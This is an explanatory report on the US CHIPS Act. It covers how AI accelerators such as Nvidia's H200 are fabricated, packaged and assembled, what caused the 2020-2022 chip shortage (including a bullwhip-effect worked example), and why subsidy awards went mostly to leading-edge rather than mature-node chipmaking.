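# US semiconductor subsidies after the 2020 chip shortage and the supply of AI chips

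## How an AI chip is made, and by whom

The United States subsidises domestic chip factories chiefly through the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022 after a long chip shortage. The act set aside $39 billion for companies that build or expand such factories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). It also created a 25% tax credit on their investment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Demand for chips that train and run AI models has risen sharply since the signing, so the law now matters for AI as well. Its effect on the supply of AI chips depends on how they are made. Production passes through several kinds of factory in several countries, and a new factory for one step adds no capacity at the others.

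A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon. An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia sells most of them, as GPUs (graphics processing units), and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Nvidia's H200 is a convenient example of how they are produced because its layout is simple, with one large processor and memory around it, and there are public estimates of what its parts cost. Newer models had overtaken it by the end of 2025.

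### From a design to a finished wafer

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs chips and leaves every stage of manufacturing to suppliers, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Engineers specify what the chip should do, turn that into an abstract model of its logic, and use design software to convert the model into a physical layout. Wccftech notes that most companies selling such software, including Cadence and Synopsys, are American. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, Grunewald and Phenicie write in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Google's record is roughly consistent with that, since it deployed its third TPU 15 months after its second, and its fourth 15 months after its third.

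The result is a set of files that describe the chip's layout and suit only one manufacturing process. Each generation of process is called a node and is named in nanometres (5nm, 3nm). A smaller number means a newer process with finer features, but the number is a label, not a measurement of anything on the chip. The labels are also loose. For example, TSMC markets the H200's process as 4nm, although it belongs to the 5nm family.

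The files go to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs in factories called fabs. For chips this advanced, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, though Nvidia also buys from Samsung of South Korea. Before fabrication can start, the foundry needs photomasks, which carry the pattern of each layer and work like stencils for light. It also needs wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, 300 mm across, on which it will make many copies of the chip at once. Specialist suppliers grow the silicon in furnaces, slice it and polish it. Five firms sell about 90% of the world's wafers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

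Inside the fab, machines build up the circuits layer by layer. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, wash away part of the coating, and etch the material that this exposes. They repeat this with other masks and materials. In between, other machines implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. The transistors, the switches that do the computing, come first, and the metal wiring that connects them goes on top. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. For the finest patterns, the foundry uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Before TSMC had begun volume production at 3nm, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a 3nm wafer would need some 30 to 35 EUV exposures.

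With all that repetition, a wafer takes about 12 weeks to finish on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a text by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, that EMSNow reposted. Those figures date from 2021, so they are only a rough guide to today's fabs. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites software that sped up some of the calculations behind photomasks by 40 to 60 times, but cautions that this brought no matching gain in wafer processing.

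What comes out is a disc covered in finished circuits. The customer pays about $17,500 for one at 5nm and $20,000 at 3nm, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the hardware behind AI. Foundries do not publish their prices, so it works from analysts' reports.)

### Testing, memory, packaging and the server

Next, machines test the wafer's circuits and saw it into rectangles called dies, which takes one to four weeks. Each die is one complete copy of the circuit, without a casing. Contamination or a small error at any of the hundreds of manufacturing steps can ruin a die. The share of dies that work is called the yield. At advanced nodes it typically runs from 50% to 85%, and it falls as dies get larger because a single defect then ruins a bigger piece of the wafer. Accelerator dies are about as large as dies get, and a wafer produces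 only dozens of good ones. For example, if an $18,500 wafer had room for 60 dies, each good die would cost about $363 at an 85% yield and about $617 at 50%.

This die does the calculating, and engineers call it logic to distinguish it from memory. It is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which supplies an AI model's numbers fast enough to keep it working. HBM makers stack memory dies and join them with vertical connections through the silicon. The only three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and Nvidia's later B300 carries 288, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The memory is made on separate production lines in other companies' plants and has to be on hand before the next step can begin.

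Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely that they work as one processor, whereas packaging used to mean only a protective casing and some connectors. Most leading accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that holds dense, short wiring between them, and the assembly is mounted on a substrate. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. TSMC packages several processors on each wafer, so analysts count packaging capacity in wafers per month, as they do for fabs. Yields for the type of CoWoS used in the H200 are 95% to 99%, but a failure is costly because the logic die and the memory are scrapped together. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks.

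Contract manufacturers then assemble and test the final products. Nvidia lists Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among its own. They mount accelerators on circuit boards, put the boards into servers, and put the servers into racks. One system of Nvidia's Blackwell generation links 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. This stage is spread across more places than the earlier ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) places it in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico.

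Epoch AI puts the fabrication of the logic die about 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships, and the packaging about 8 weeks before. The packaging figure is fairly firm, but the fabrication figure depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* uses 12 weeks, and its methodology uses 10, measured from when the wafer is complete. Adding the 14 to 20 weeks that an advanced wafer spends in the fab to those 10 weeks gives roughly half a year. An accelerator that ships in December was probably a blank wafer in May or June.

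### An accelerator beside a car chip

Most of the world's chips are very different from the H200, a leading-edge chip made with one of the newest processes or one close to them. A microcontroller, the small computer that runs a car's windows or brakes, is made on a mature node, a process many years old and roughly 28nm or above. The figures for the microcontroller are typical values, since there are thousands of models.

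| | Nvidia H200 | Car microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 4nm, with EUV lithography | Usually 28nm or older, without EUV |
| Size | About 800 square millimetres; dozens of good dies per wafer | A few square millimetres to a few dozen; often thousands per wafer |
| Memory | 141 gigabytes of HBM beside the die | A few megabytes, mostly on the die |
| Packaging | CoWoS | Conventional |
| Price | Parts cost about $3,480; sells for tens of thousands of dollars | Often a few dollars |
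| Designer | Nvidia | Firms such as Renesas, NXP and Infineon |
| Maker | TSMC | The designer's own fabs, or foundries such as TSMC and GlobalFoundries |

TSMC makes both car chips and AI chips. According to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), cars brought in 4% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 66%. TSMC also makes the two kinds of chip on different production lines. A plant built for 28nm has no EUV machines and cannot make accelerator dies. The new fab that TSMC is building with partners in Germany, for automotive and industrial chips, will therefore not add to the supply of Nvidia's accelerators.

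### Why capacity is slow to add

A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars. The Congressional Research Service puts the estimated cost of Samsung's projects in Austin and Taylor, Texas, at $37 billion, and TSMC's capital budget for 2026 alone is $60 billion to $64 billion. Much of the money is spent on tools. SemiAnalysis estimated that an EUV machine costs $150 million and that ten of them could handle only about 15,000 3nm wafers a month. At that rate, a plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month would need about 67 machines, or about $10 billion for one kind of tool. The estimate is several years old, and prices and speeds have changed, so the $10 billion is only a rough guide.

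More money does not make a new fab much faster to set up either. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in spring 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, SemiWiki reports. If the node is also new, TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop the process, build the capacity and ramp it up. Part of that time goes to improving yields, which are poor on a new line until engineers find the causes, tool by tool. Even in Taiwan, with a process it already runs, TSMC cannot go much faster. In October 2026 it announced another 3nm fab in Tainan, in the south of the island, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on that month's earnings call.

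A fab also has to stay busy to recover its cost, most of which is spent before the first wafer comes out. A hypothetical fab that costs $20 billion, can process 50,000 wafers a month and has to recover its cost over five years would need to earn back about $6,700 per wafer at full capacity and $13,300 at half capacity. The higher figure would take up most of the roughly $18,500 that a 4nm wafer sells for, before the cost of staff, chemicals and power. Fuller use raises margins, and TSMC named it as one reason its gross margin reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

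A fab's size also matters. On its website, TSMC compares fabs with capacities of about 10,000, 25,000 and more than 100,000 wafers a month, and rates the largest best on operating cost and on how long a wafer takes to make. A company with a huge site therefore has good reason to expand it before starting a small one in another country.

So a foundry that builds for today's orders is betting on demand three or more years out. Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand would last, when the budget at stake was $52 billion to $56 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. Even TSMC can be left with empty capacity. Its Fab 15B in central Taiwan ran at around 70% of capacity for a long time before filling up from the end of 2025, according to the analyst newsletter Global Semi Research.

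The fastest way to add capacity is to convert an existing plant, which takes much less time than building a new one but works only where a suitable plant exists. TSMC is installing 3nm equipment in part of that same fab, where the workforce is already in place, and aims to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year. It is also converting 5nm tools to 3nm work elsewhere in Taiwan, but this reduces the output of 5nm wafers, which accelerators also use.

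### The three inputs

Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor out of a whole wafer and keeps 44 gigabytes of fast memory on the silicon itself, so it doesn't need HBM stacks. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a January 2026 agreement, worth more than $10 billion, under which Cerebras will supply OpenAI with computing capacity through 2028. Cerebras's design is still an exception. The leading accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all need logic dies from an advanced node, stacks of HBM, and advanced packaging to join them, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Logic dies made in a new American fab still have to be packaged with HBM before they can be sold as accelerators.

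## What caused the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

From late 2020, carmakers and many other manufacturers could not buy all the chips they needed. Most of the missing chips were cheap parts from mature nodes, such as microcontrollers and power regulators, which had little in common with an AI accelerator. *Understanding the global chip shortages* (Kleinhans and Hess, 2021) describes overlapping shortages of wafer capacity, machines that package older chips, and a film used in chip substrates. The car industry's shortage is the best documented, and it did a lot to make chips a political issue.

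### From cancelled orders to idle car plants

In the first half of 2020, carmakers expected the pandemic to cut their sales and cancelled chip orders. Makers of laptops, games consoles and servers soon took up the freed capacity, because people had to work and study at home and companies needed servers for video calls. Chinese companies were also stockpiling chips. The United States had restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2019, and other Chinese companies feared that they would face restrictions too.

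Car production then recovered sooner than the carmakers had planned for. US output was back at its 2019 level by July 2020, according to *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022) from the Chicago Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks. Carmakers have suppliers deliver parts just before the assembly line needs them, so they had few chips in stock and soon ran out. When they tried to order more, the fabs were nearly full. Kleinhans and Hess put average utilisation at already 95% in the third quarter of 2020. US car output fell below its 2019 level again from November.

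The carmakers had little leverage. Their industry bought only about 8.6% of the world's chips by value in 2021, the Chicago Fed notes. They also could not easily switch factories, because a chip's design suits one manufacturing process and safety rules require both the chip and its production process to be certified. Before the pandemic, a car chip took three to four months from order to shipment. In 2021 and 2022 the wait grew to a year or longer, according to S&P Global Mobility, a firm that forecasts car production.

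More fab capacity would have solved the problem, but it takes years to add, and chipmakers had little reason to add it for mature nodes. Jason Sachs, an engineer at the American chipmaker Microchip, explains on EmbeddedRelated that older chips are cheap because the fabs paid off their machines long ago. A new plant would have to buy new machines and could not cover its costs at those prices. Analysts cited by the Chicago Fed put the growth of mature capacity at 2% a year, against more than 10% for the whole industry. Many older chips also come from fabs that use 200 mm wafers, and *The Strategic Importance of Legacy Chips*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that tools for that size are hard to find. Even companies that ordered tools got them late, partly because the toolmakers could not get enough chips.

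Chip prices rose steeply, and common microcontrollers cost five times as much in the autumn of 2021 as a year earlier, according to CSIS. By then many buyers were ordering more than they needed.

### How a small rise in demand becomes a large one at the fab

Companies in a supply chain usually see only their direct customers' orders. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) showed that orders can vary more than actual sales, and that the distortion tends to grow with each step away from the final customer. The paper calls this the bullwhip effect, because a small movement of the hand becomes a large one at the tip of the whip.

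For example, a distributor might sell 100 chips a week and buy them from a packaging plant, which buys the unpackaged dies from a fab. The distributor waits two weeks for a delivery and the packaging plant waits four. These waiting times come from a model of the chip industry by Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*. Each company wants enough chips in stock or on order to cover its waiting time plus one week, assuming demand stays at this week's level. The distributor therefore has 300 chips in stock or on order, and the packaging plant has 500.

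Now customers start to buy 110 chips a week. After the first week, the distributor has 190 left. It wants three weeks' worth at the new rate, or 330, so it orders 140. The packaging plant takes this for a jump in demand from 100 to 140. After filling the order, it has 360 left. It wants five weeks' worth at 140, or 700, so it orders 340 from the fab.

| Week | Customers buy | Distributor orders | Packaging plant orders from the fab |
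|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 140 | 340 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

So a 10% rise in sales more than triples the fab's orders for one week, and the fab gets none the next week, even though nobody in the example panics or miscalculates. Real companies react less sharply because they don't treat one week's sales as a trend. If both companies forecast from the average of the last four weeks, orders at the fab still rise 39%, to about 139 a week, for four weeks and then dip to about 101.

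The size of the bullwhip effect depends heavily on such assumptions. Arief simulated a four-step chip supply chain and found that the variance of orders grew 427-fold from one end to the other. But the severity of the effect differed by a factor of 155 between invented demand data and the industry's real billings. The numbers in the table are therefore not estimates of what happened in 2020.

Buyers also over-order deliberately when chips are scarce. Suppose ten buyers need 11 chips each, but the fab can make only 105 and divides them in proportion to orders. Each buyer gets 10.5. If one of them orders 12, it gets slightly more than the 11 it needs, and the others get about 10.4. All ten therefore have a reason to inflate their orders. If they all order 22, each still gets 10.5, and the fab has orders for 220 chips when the real need is 110. The fab's owner cannot tell from those orders how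 much new capacity would still have customers in three years.

Good evidence that buyers behave this way comes from outside the chip industry. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, a statistical study of one supplier and 73 stores, found that stores rushed to build up stocks when they expected shortages. These runs increased the measured bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%, which is noticeable but far from the whole effect. For chips, the evidence is more circumstantial. *Bottlenecks* (Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul, 2021), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists precautionary hoarding among the factors that made the shortages worse. A later BIS bulletin, *Global supply chain disruptions* (Igan, Rungcharoenkitkul and Takahashi, 2022), uses hoarding to explain why some chips were still scarce while others were in glut, but it cites a news report for this and does not measure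 the hoarding. The glut that followed fits the explanation, since buyers with full warehouses stop ordering.

### Lost vehicles, and the part played by fires and lockdowns

US factories built an average of 11.2 million cars and light trucks a year in the five years before the pandemic, but just under 9 million in both 2020 and 2021. The Chicago Fed projected that carmakers worldwide would build over 35 million fewer vehicles from 2020 through 2022 than they would have at their 2019 pace. That total includes production lost to plant closures in spring 2020 and to shortages of workers and other parts, so it overstates the effect of the chip shortage.

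S&P Global Mobility counts only losses it can trace to chips. It identifies them by comparing carmakers' announcements with its own estimates of what they had planned to build. The figures for the first two quarters of 2021 are earlier estimates by Fulthorpe and Amsrud of the same business, then called IHS Markit.

| Period | Vehicles lost worldwide for lack of chips |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021 | 1.44 million |
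| Second quarter of 2021 | 2.60 million |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 3.5 million |
| All of 2021 | More than 9.5 million |
| All of 2022 | 3 million |
| First half of 2023 | About 524,000 |

The losses for 2021 and 2022 come to about 12.5 million vehicles, a little over a third of the Chicago Fed's total. Other estimates for 2021 are somewhat lower, including the shortfall of nearly 8 million cars given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

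Meanwhile, accidents and bad weather kept stopping chip plants. Kleinhans and Hess list sixteen incidents in 2020 and 2021, from a one-hour power cut at a Micron fab in Taiwan to a drought that threatened TSMC's water supply. Even a short stop can be expensive, because a power failure can ruin wafers at every stage of production.

Two of the best-known incidents came within weeks of each other. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off power in Texas and stopped Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs. Samsung said the stoppage in Austin affected about 71,000 wafers and cost it 300 billion to 400 billion won (up to about $360 million), The Korea Times (2021) reported. The plant was back at 90% of normal output by the end of March. On 19 March, a fire broke out at Renesas' plant in Naka, Japan. Renesas supplied 30% of the world's car microcontrollers. The damaged line restarted on 17 April and regained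 full output on 24 June, according to Renesas' *update 10 notice regarding semiconductor manufacturing factory naka factory fire production capacity* (2021). Just after the fire, the company expected to lose 17 billion yen in revenue, SupplyChainBrain's *Fire and Ice Aggravate Chip Supply Headache for Car Industry* (2021) reported. That was about 2.4% of its revenue for the previous year.

After the fire and the freeze, IHS Markit raised its forecast of first-quarter losses from 1 million vehicles to nearly 1.3 million, Reuters reported in *Global auto recovery to take more hits from Japan chip plant fire*. Losses rose by another 1.16 million between the first quarter and the second. If the two incidents caused all of that rise as well as the 300,000 added to the forecast, they accounted for about 1.5 million lost vehicles, or some 15% of the year's losses. This estimate is generous, because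 there were other problems that spring too.

Vehicle production losses were worst in the third quarter of 2021, after both plants had recovered. Fulthorpe and Amsrud wrote that by August the bottleneck was moving from the fabs to the plants that package and test chips. Many of those plants are in Malaysia, which was in lockdown, and packaging needs more workers on site than a fab does. They expected third-quarter losses of 1.8 million to 2.1 million vehicles, but the later estimate was 3.5 million. Their forecast left out cuts that Toyota had just announced, so the gap of roughly 1.5 million is not a precise measure of the lockdowns' effect. Still, the lockdowns probably did at least as much damage as the better-known fire and freeze.

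These incidents would have mattered much less in a normal year, because carmakers would have had some stock left and other fabs would have had some spare capacity. Toyota kept its plants running much longer than most of its competitors, which Kleinhans and Hess attribute partly to its reserves of critical chips.

### The Commerce Department's survey

In September 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked chipmakers and their customers to describe the shortage. More than 150 companies replied, including nearly every large chipmaker. The department published the findings in January 2022 in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*.

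Buyers reported that their median stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5 days' worth in 2021. With stocks that low, a lockdown that closed a supplier in Asia for two or three weeks might force a car plant in Michigan to send its workers home. Median demand for the chips buyers singled out was up to 17% higher than in 2019. Respondents named a lack of fab capacity as the main bottleneck and did not expect the problem to go away within six months.

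The most useful part of the survey is the list of nodes in short supply:

- microcontrollers made at 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250nm
- analog chips, which handle power, sound and radio signals, made at 40, 130, 160, 180 and 800nm
- optoelectronic chips, which go into sensors and switches, made at 65, 110 and 180nm

The department gave these as examples, but the newest process on the list, 40nm, was more than a decade old by then and several generations behind the one used to make the H200.

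The survey is weak evidence about the whole market, because replies were voluntary and buyers answered about the chips that gave them the most trouble. The figure for stocks is based on answers from only 25 chip users, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. The department also said that fabs had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, but it took that number from a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members stood to gain from subsidies.

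The department used the results to press Congress for $52 billion in chip funding, saying in a press release that the data confirmed an "urgent need" for the bill. Leopold (2022) disputed this in *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, arguing that the data mostly confirmed that supply chains were in trouble. The survey is good evidence that certain older chips were scarce in 2021. It could not show that new American fabs were the best remedy, because it did not compare them with larger stocks, longer contracts or any other remedy.

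### Did the supply of car chips really fall?

The market research firm IC Insights attributes the automotive chip shortage to a sudden jump in demand. Evertiq's *The reason behind the automotive industry IC shortage* reports the firm's count of 52.4 billion chips shipped to the car industry in 2021, 30% more than in 2020 and 27% more than in 2019. IC Insights says chipmakers did remarkably well, and it rejects the usual explanation that carmakers cancelled their orders and then found that chipmakers had no capacity for them.

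These figures suggest that supply did not collapse. They imply that chip shipments to carmakers fell by only around 2%, from about 41 billion in 2019 to 40 billion in 2020. World car production fell by 16% in 2020, according to S&P Global Mobility, so carmakers received more chips per vehicle over the year than before. Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul show that chip exports from Taiwan and South Korea were also well above their 2019 level by late 2021.

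Some of the extra chips probably went into stockpiles, but cars also contained more chips than before. Carmakers built about 88 million vehicles in 2019, and Fulthorpe and Amsrud forecast about 81 million for 2021. Dividing the shipments by these numbers gives about 470 chips per vehicle in 2019 and 650 in 2021, an increase of 38%. The Chicago Fed reports that the average number of chips in a vehicle doubled between 2017 and 2021, which at a steady pace would mean about 41% every two years. The two rates are similar, so new electronics could account for nearly all of the growth in shipments. Actual output in 2021 was probably lower than the August forecast, which would mean more chips were shipped per vehicle and leaves room for some hoarding.

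However, IC Insights goes too far in treating the annual total as an answer to the carmakers' complaint. A car needs every one of its chips, so a plant with plenty of sensors but no engine microcontrollers cannot finish the car. According to CSIS, Apple had the same problem in 2021, when it cut its production plans for the iPhone 13 Pro Max because it lacked parts that cost a few cents. Annual totals also don't show shortages within the year. The carmakers ran short in the last months of 2020, when other customers had filled the fabs.

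The Chicago Fed calls the usual story "accurate" but "incomplete", which seems right. The cancelled orders help explain why the shortage began when it did and why carmakers were near the back of the queue. They cannot explain why it was still going on two years later, when chipmakers could have moved capacity back. The growing number of chips in each car and the slow growth of mature capacity, at only 2% a year, explain that much better.

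### The end of the shortage at the leading edge

The shortage eased for newer chips before older ones. During 2022, people bought fewer computers and phones, which use many of the newest chips. In July and August, Qualcomm, Intel, Sony and Nvidia all forecast weaker spending on consumer electronics. On 3 November, Microchip's chairman, Steve Sanghi, told analysts that a customer looking for capacity at 7, 10 or 14nm could "have everything you need", according to EmbeddedRelated. He said capacity at older nodes, where Microchip makes most of its chips, was still extremely tight and would stay so well into 2023.

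Memory chips went from shortage to glut, and by 2023 their prices had fallen by double-digit percentages, according to Arief. The shortage lasted longer for carmakers. S&P Global Mobility declared it "mostly" over for them in July 2023, when there were enough chips for about 22 million vehicles a quarter. Supplies of several types were still tight, but deliveries had become predictable enough for carmakers to plan production.

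### AI accelerators during the shortage

The evidence that the shortage affected AI accelerators is thin and mostly indirect. The best evidence concerns substrates, the small boards on which finished processors sit. Substrates for graphics cards and servers contain an insulating film called ABF. The few companies that make these substrates, in Taiwan and Japan, had invested little in new capacity because margins were low. Demand then jumped. Unimicron, one of the largest suppliers, had two fires, and three suppliers had yield problems. Kleinhans and Hess report that by March 2021 analysts expected supply to fall at least 25% short of demand, with waits of more than a year. Nvidia was among the customers looking for additional suppliers. Accelerators also need substrates, so Nvidia's data-centre products were exposed to the same problem as its gaming cards.

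Fab capacity may also have limited the supply of AI accelerators. TSMC's chief executive said in spring 2021 that its fabs had been running at over 100% of capacity for a year, and accelerators had to share its advanced lines with phone processors and other chips. But the Commerce Department's list of scarce chips includes no advanced logic, and CSIS says the shortage was overwhelmingly of older chips. None of these accounts gives a number for delayed or missing accelerators, though analysts counted the cars lost each quarter. Any effect on accelerators was probably small compared with that of the 2026 memory shortage. Nvidia made the A100, its main data-centre accelerator of those years, on a 7nm process, and by November 2022 capacity at 7nm was easy to find, while carmakers were still waiting for microcontrollers.

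## Why a shortage of older chips led to a law that mainly funds advanced ones

Congress designed the subsidy programme behind the CHIPS Act before most carmakers knew they would run short of chips. Senators introduced the first version in June 2020, while carmakers were still cancelling orders. The later shortage helped to get the programme funded. This timing largely explains why the law has mostly paid for factories that will not make microcontrollers, the chips that had been in short supply.

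### How the law came about

The June 2020 bill, the CHIPS for America Act, largely became Section 9902 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service, this section allows the Commerce Secretary to help pay for American plants that make, test or package chips. But Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another, and the defence act provided no money. In April 2021 Senator John Cornyn of Texas and his colleagues were still asking President Biden to fund the programme.

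In June 2021 the Senate passed the United States Innovation and Competition Act, a broad bill on research and rivalry with China that included $52 billion for chips. Nineteen Republicans voted for it. The House passed its own version in February 2022, and the two chambers took until late July to agree on a narrower law, the CHIPS Act. It put $50 billion into a Commerce Department fund, including the $39 billion for factories, and added the tax credit.

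| Date | Step | The shortage at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Senators introduce the CHIPS for America Act | Carmakers are cancelling chip orders |
| 1 January 2021 | The defence act becomes law, with a programme but no money | Some carmakers have begun to run short |
| June 2021 | The Senate passes its bill, with $52 billion for chips | Carmakers lose 2.6 million vehicles in the quarter |
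| 9 August 2022 | Biden signs the CHIPS Act | Car chips are still scarce, but demand for phones and computers is falling |

### The arguments for it

Supporters gave several reasons for the subsidies, and these did not all call for the same chips.

The most visible effect of the shortage was empty car lots. North American carmakers cut 4.3 million vehicles from their production plans between the start of 2021 and mid-2022, according to CSIS, and the Commerce Department blamed the shortage for adding to inflation. This was an argument for subsidizing mature-node chips, which make up 95% of the chips the American car industry uses.

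Supporters also pointed to Semiconductor Industry Association figures showing that the US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022. But a country's share can fall while its capacity grows. World capacity rose by about 10% a year from 2010 to 2020, or about 2.6-fold, so a country that added 30% to its own capacity would still have lost half its share. The figures also cover all kinds of chips, so they don't show which kinds the US should make more of.

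Reliance on Taiwan was mainly an argument for subsidizing advanced chips. American companies account for 46% of the world's chip design sales, but in 2020 the United States had only 7% of the foundry capacity for logic chips, as Borges, Deng and Heng note in *Innovation Lightbulb*. TSMC earns about 75% of its revenue from customers in North America. If those customers lost access to its fabs, they would have few other places to have their most advanced chips made.

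The worry about China covered both leadership in advanced technology and older chips. China was spending heavily on new fabs, and because American export controls blocked its access to advanced tools, much of the money was likely to go into older processes, those of 28nm and above. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned that this would give Beijing "coercive leverage over every country and industry" that depends on such chips.

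Some members of Congress also wanted American plants to supply the chips in American weapons. That could justify funding plants that make older or advanced chips, since many military systems run on older ones. Creating jobs was a reason to fund almost any factory.

Ekelund (2026), in *New SIPA Research Finds that the CHIPS Act Created Jobs*, interviewed Eric Verhoogen, a Columbia University economist who has studied the law's effect on employment. Verhoogen thinks national security and supply-chain resilience, especially concerns about China and Taiwan, were probably stronger motives for the law than jobs. This is an informed opinion rather than a finding, since his study measured employment and did not examine why members of Congress voted as they did. But it fits the dates and wording of Section 9902, which already gave national security and economic competitiveness as its aims.

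### What the shortage added

The bill came before the shortage, so the shortage cannot be the reason the programme exists, but it probably helped secure the money. The Senate voted for $52 billion in a quarter when car plants stood idle, and the Commerce Department's survey later added to the pressure on the House. The idle plants also gave members from car-making states a reason to care about chips, even though many of those states had no prospect of a leading-edge fab.

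Even so, the shortage did not get the law passed quickly. Carmakers' losses peaked in the third quarter of 2021, but the House did not pass a bill until the following February. Verhoogen believes it was probably important that both parties shared the security concerns. The shortage may well have brought the money forward by a year or more, though there is no way to test this.

The shortage's clearest effect on the law was the $2 billion that a group of senators secured specifically for older chips, only about 5% of the law's $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies.

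### Where the awards went

Congress mostly let the Commerce Department decide the rest of the split. It told the department to prioritize projects that would close supply gaps "across a diverse range of technology and process nodes" and those that would secure chips for national security and technology leadership. The Biden administration planned to spend about $10 billion, roughly a quarter of the money, on mature and current-generation chips, specialty technologies and suppliers.

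By the end of January 2025 the department had awarded up to $30.7 billion in direct funding to 19 companies and lent two of them $5.5 billion. The first three shares in the table come from the Congressional Research Service, and the last row is the remainder. The amounts are approximate.

| Type of project | Share of award funding | Amount | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 59% | $18 billion | Intel, TSMC, Samsung |
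| Leading-edge memory | 20% | $6 billion | Micron |
| Current-generation and mature-node chips | 10% | $3 billion | Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries |
| Other, including packaging and materials | About 11% | $3 billion | Amkor, GlobalWafers and others |

The 59% excludes another $3 billion that Intel received through Secure Enclave, a Defense Department programme for advanced chips that the CHIPS Act also funded. Even if everything in the last two rows counts towards the planned $10 billion, the total is only about $6.5 billion. By then, another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements worth about $1.6 billion, which would still have left the total short of $10 billion.

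Comparing dollar amounts exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because leading-edge fabs cost much more to build. Samsung's award covers 12.8% of its planned investment in Texas, and the $225 million award to Bosch, the German car-parts maker, covers about 11% of a $2 billion plant. The government is paying a similar share of both projects, though Samsung gets 21 times as much money. The table also leaves out the tax credit, which is open to mature-node plants too.

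### The case for the split, and the case against it

The main argument for favouring advanced chips is that their supply depends on Taiwan. American companies still make many older chips, as do plants in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, but almost all of the most advanced logic chips come from one company, TSMC, whose newest fabs are mostly in Taiwan. A war or blockade there would leave American chip designers with few alternatives. New fabs take years to build, so a government worried about this risk has to fund them before a crisis begins.

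Shortages of car chips are also easier to guard against in other ways, such as stockpiling. CSIS cites an estimate that the world's carmakers bought about $38.7 billion of chips in 2020, so a two-month reserve of all of them would have tied up about $6.5 billion. If deliveries then fell 10% short of what carmakers needed, roughly the scale of their losses in 2021, the reserve would last 20 months. This calculation is optimistic because some microcontrollers were much scarcer than the average chip and would have run out sooner. Carmakers would also have to build up the reserve while fabs had capacity to spare. Still, the calculation suggests that a government worried only about idle car plants might do better to encourage larger stocks than to build fabs.

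Critics of the split point out that the shortage that moved Congress could happen again. Most of the growth in demand for car chips comes from electric drive, automated driving and internet connections, and CSIS expects more than two-thirds of the chips for these uses to be made on mature nodes through 2030. When CSIS wrote, before the awards, only about a sixth of the industry's investment was going into older chips, because the returns are low. The argument for public money is stronger where private investors avoid something the economy needs than where customers are eager to pay for new fabs.

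European manufacturers made the same complaint in 2022, when Intel announced plans to invest €30 billion, with public support, in a leading-edge fab in Magdeburg, Germany. Executives said the fab's chips "would not match the needs of European industry", which mostly uses older chips in cars and machinery.

China's expansion complicates this argument. If Chinese fabs flood the market with cheap older chips, an ordinary shortage becomes less likely, but a competing American plant also becomes less likely to make a profit. A construction grant lowers the cost of building the plant but doesn't raise the price its chips sell for. CSIS itself expects that governments would have to block underpriced Chinese imports or watch their own producers decline, as happened with solar panels. Grants for mature-node fabs would therefore probably need to be combined with tariffs or guaranteed customers.

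Cheap imports can also stop for political reasons. The Congressional Research Service cites a March 2026 news report that China warned of new chip shortages amid a worsening dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple, inexpensive chips. More leading-edge fabs in Arizona would not help a carmaker that couldn't get Nexperia's parts.

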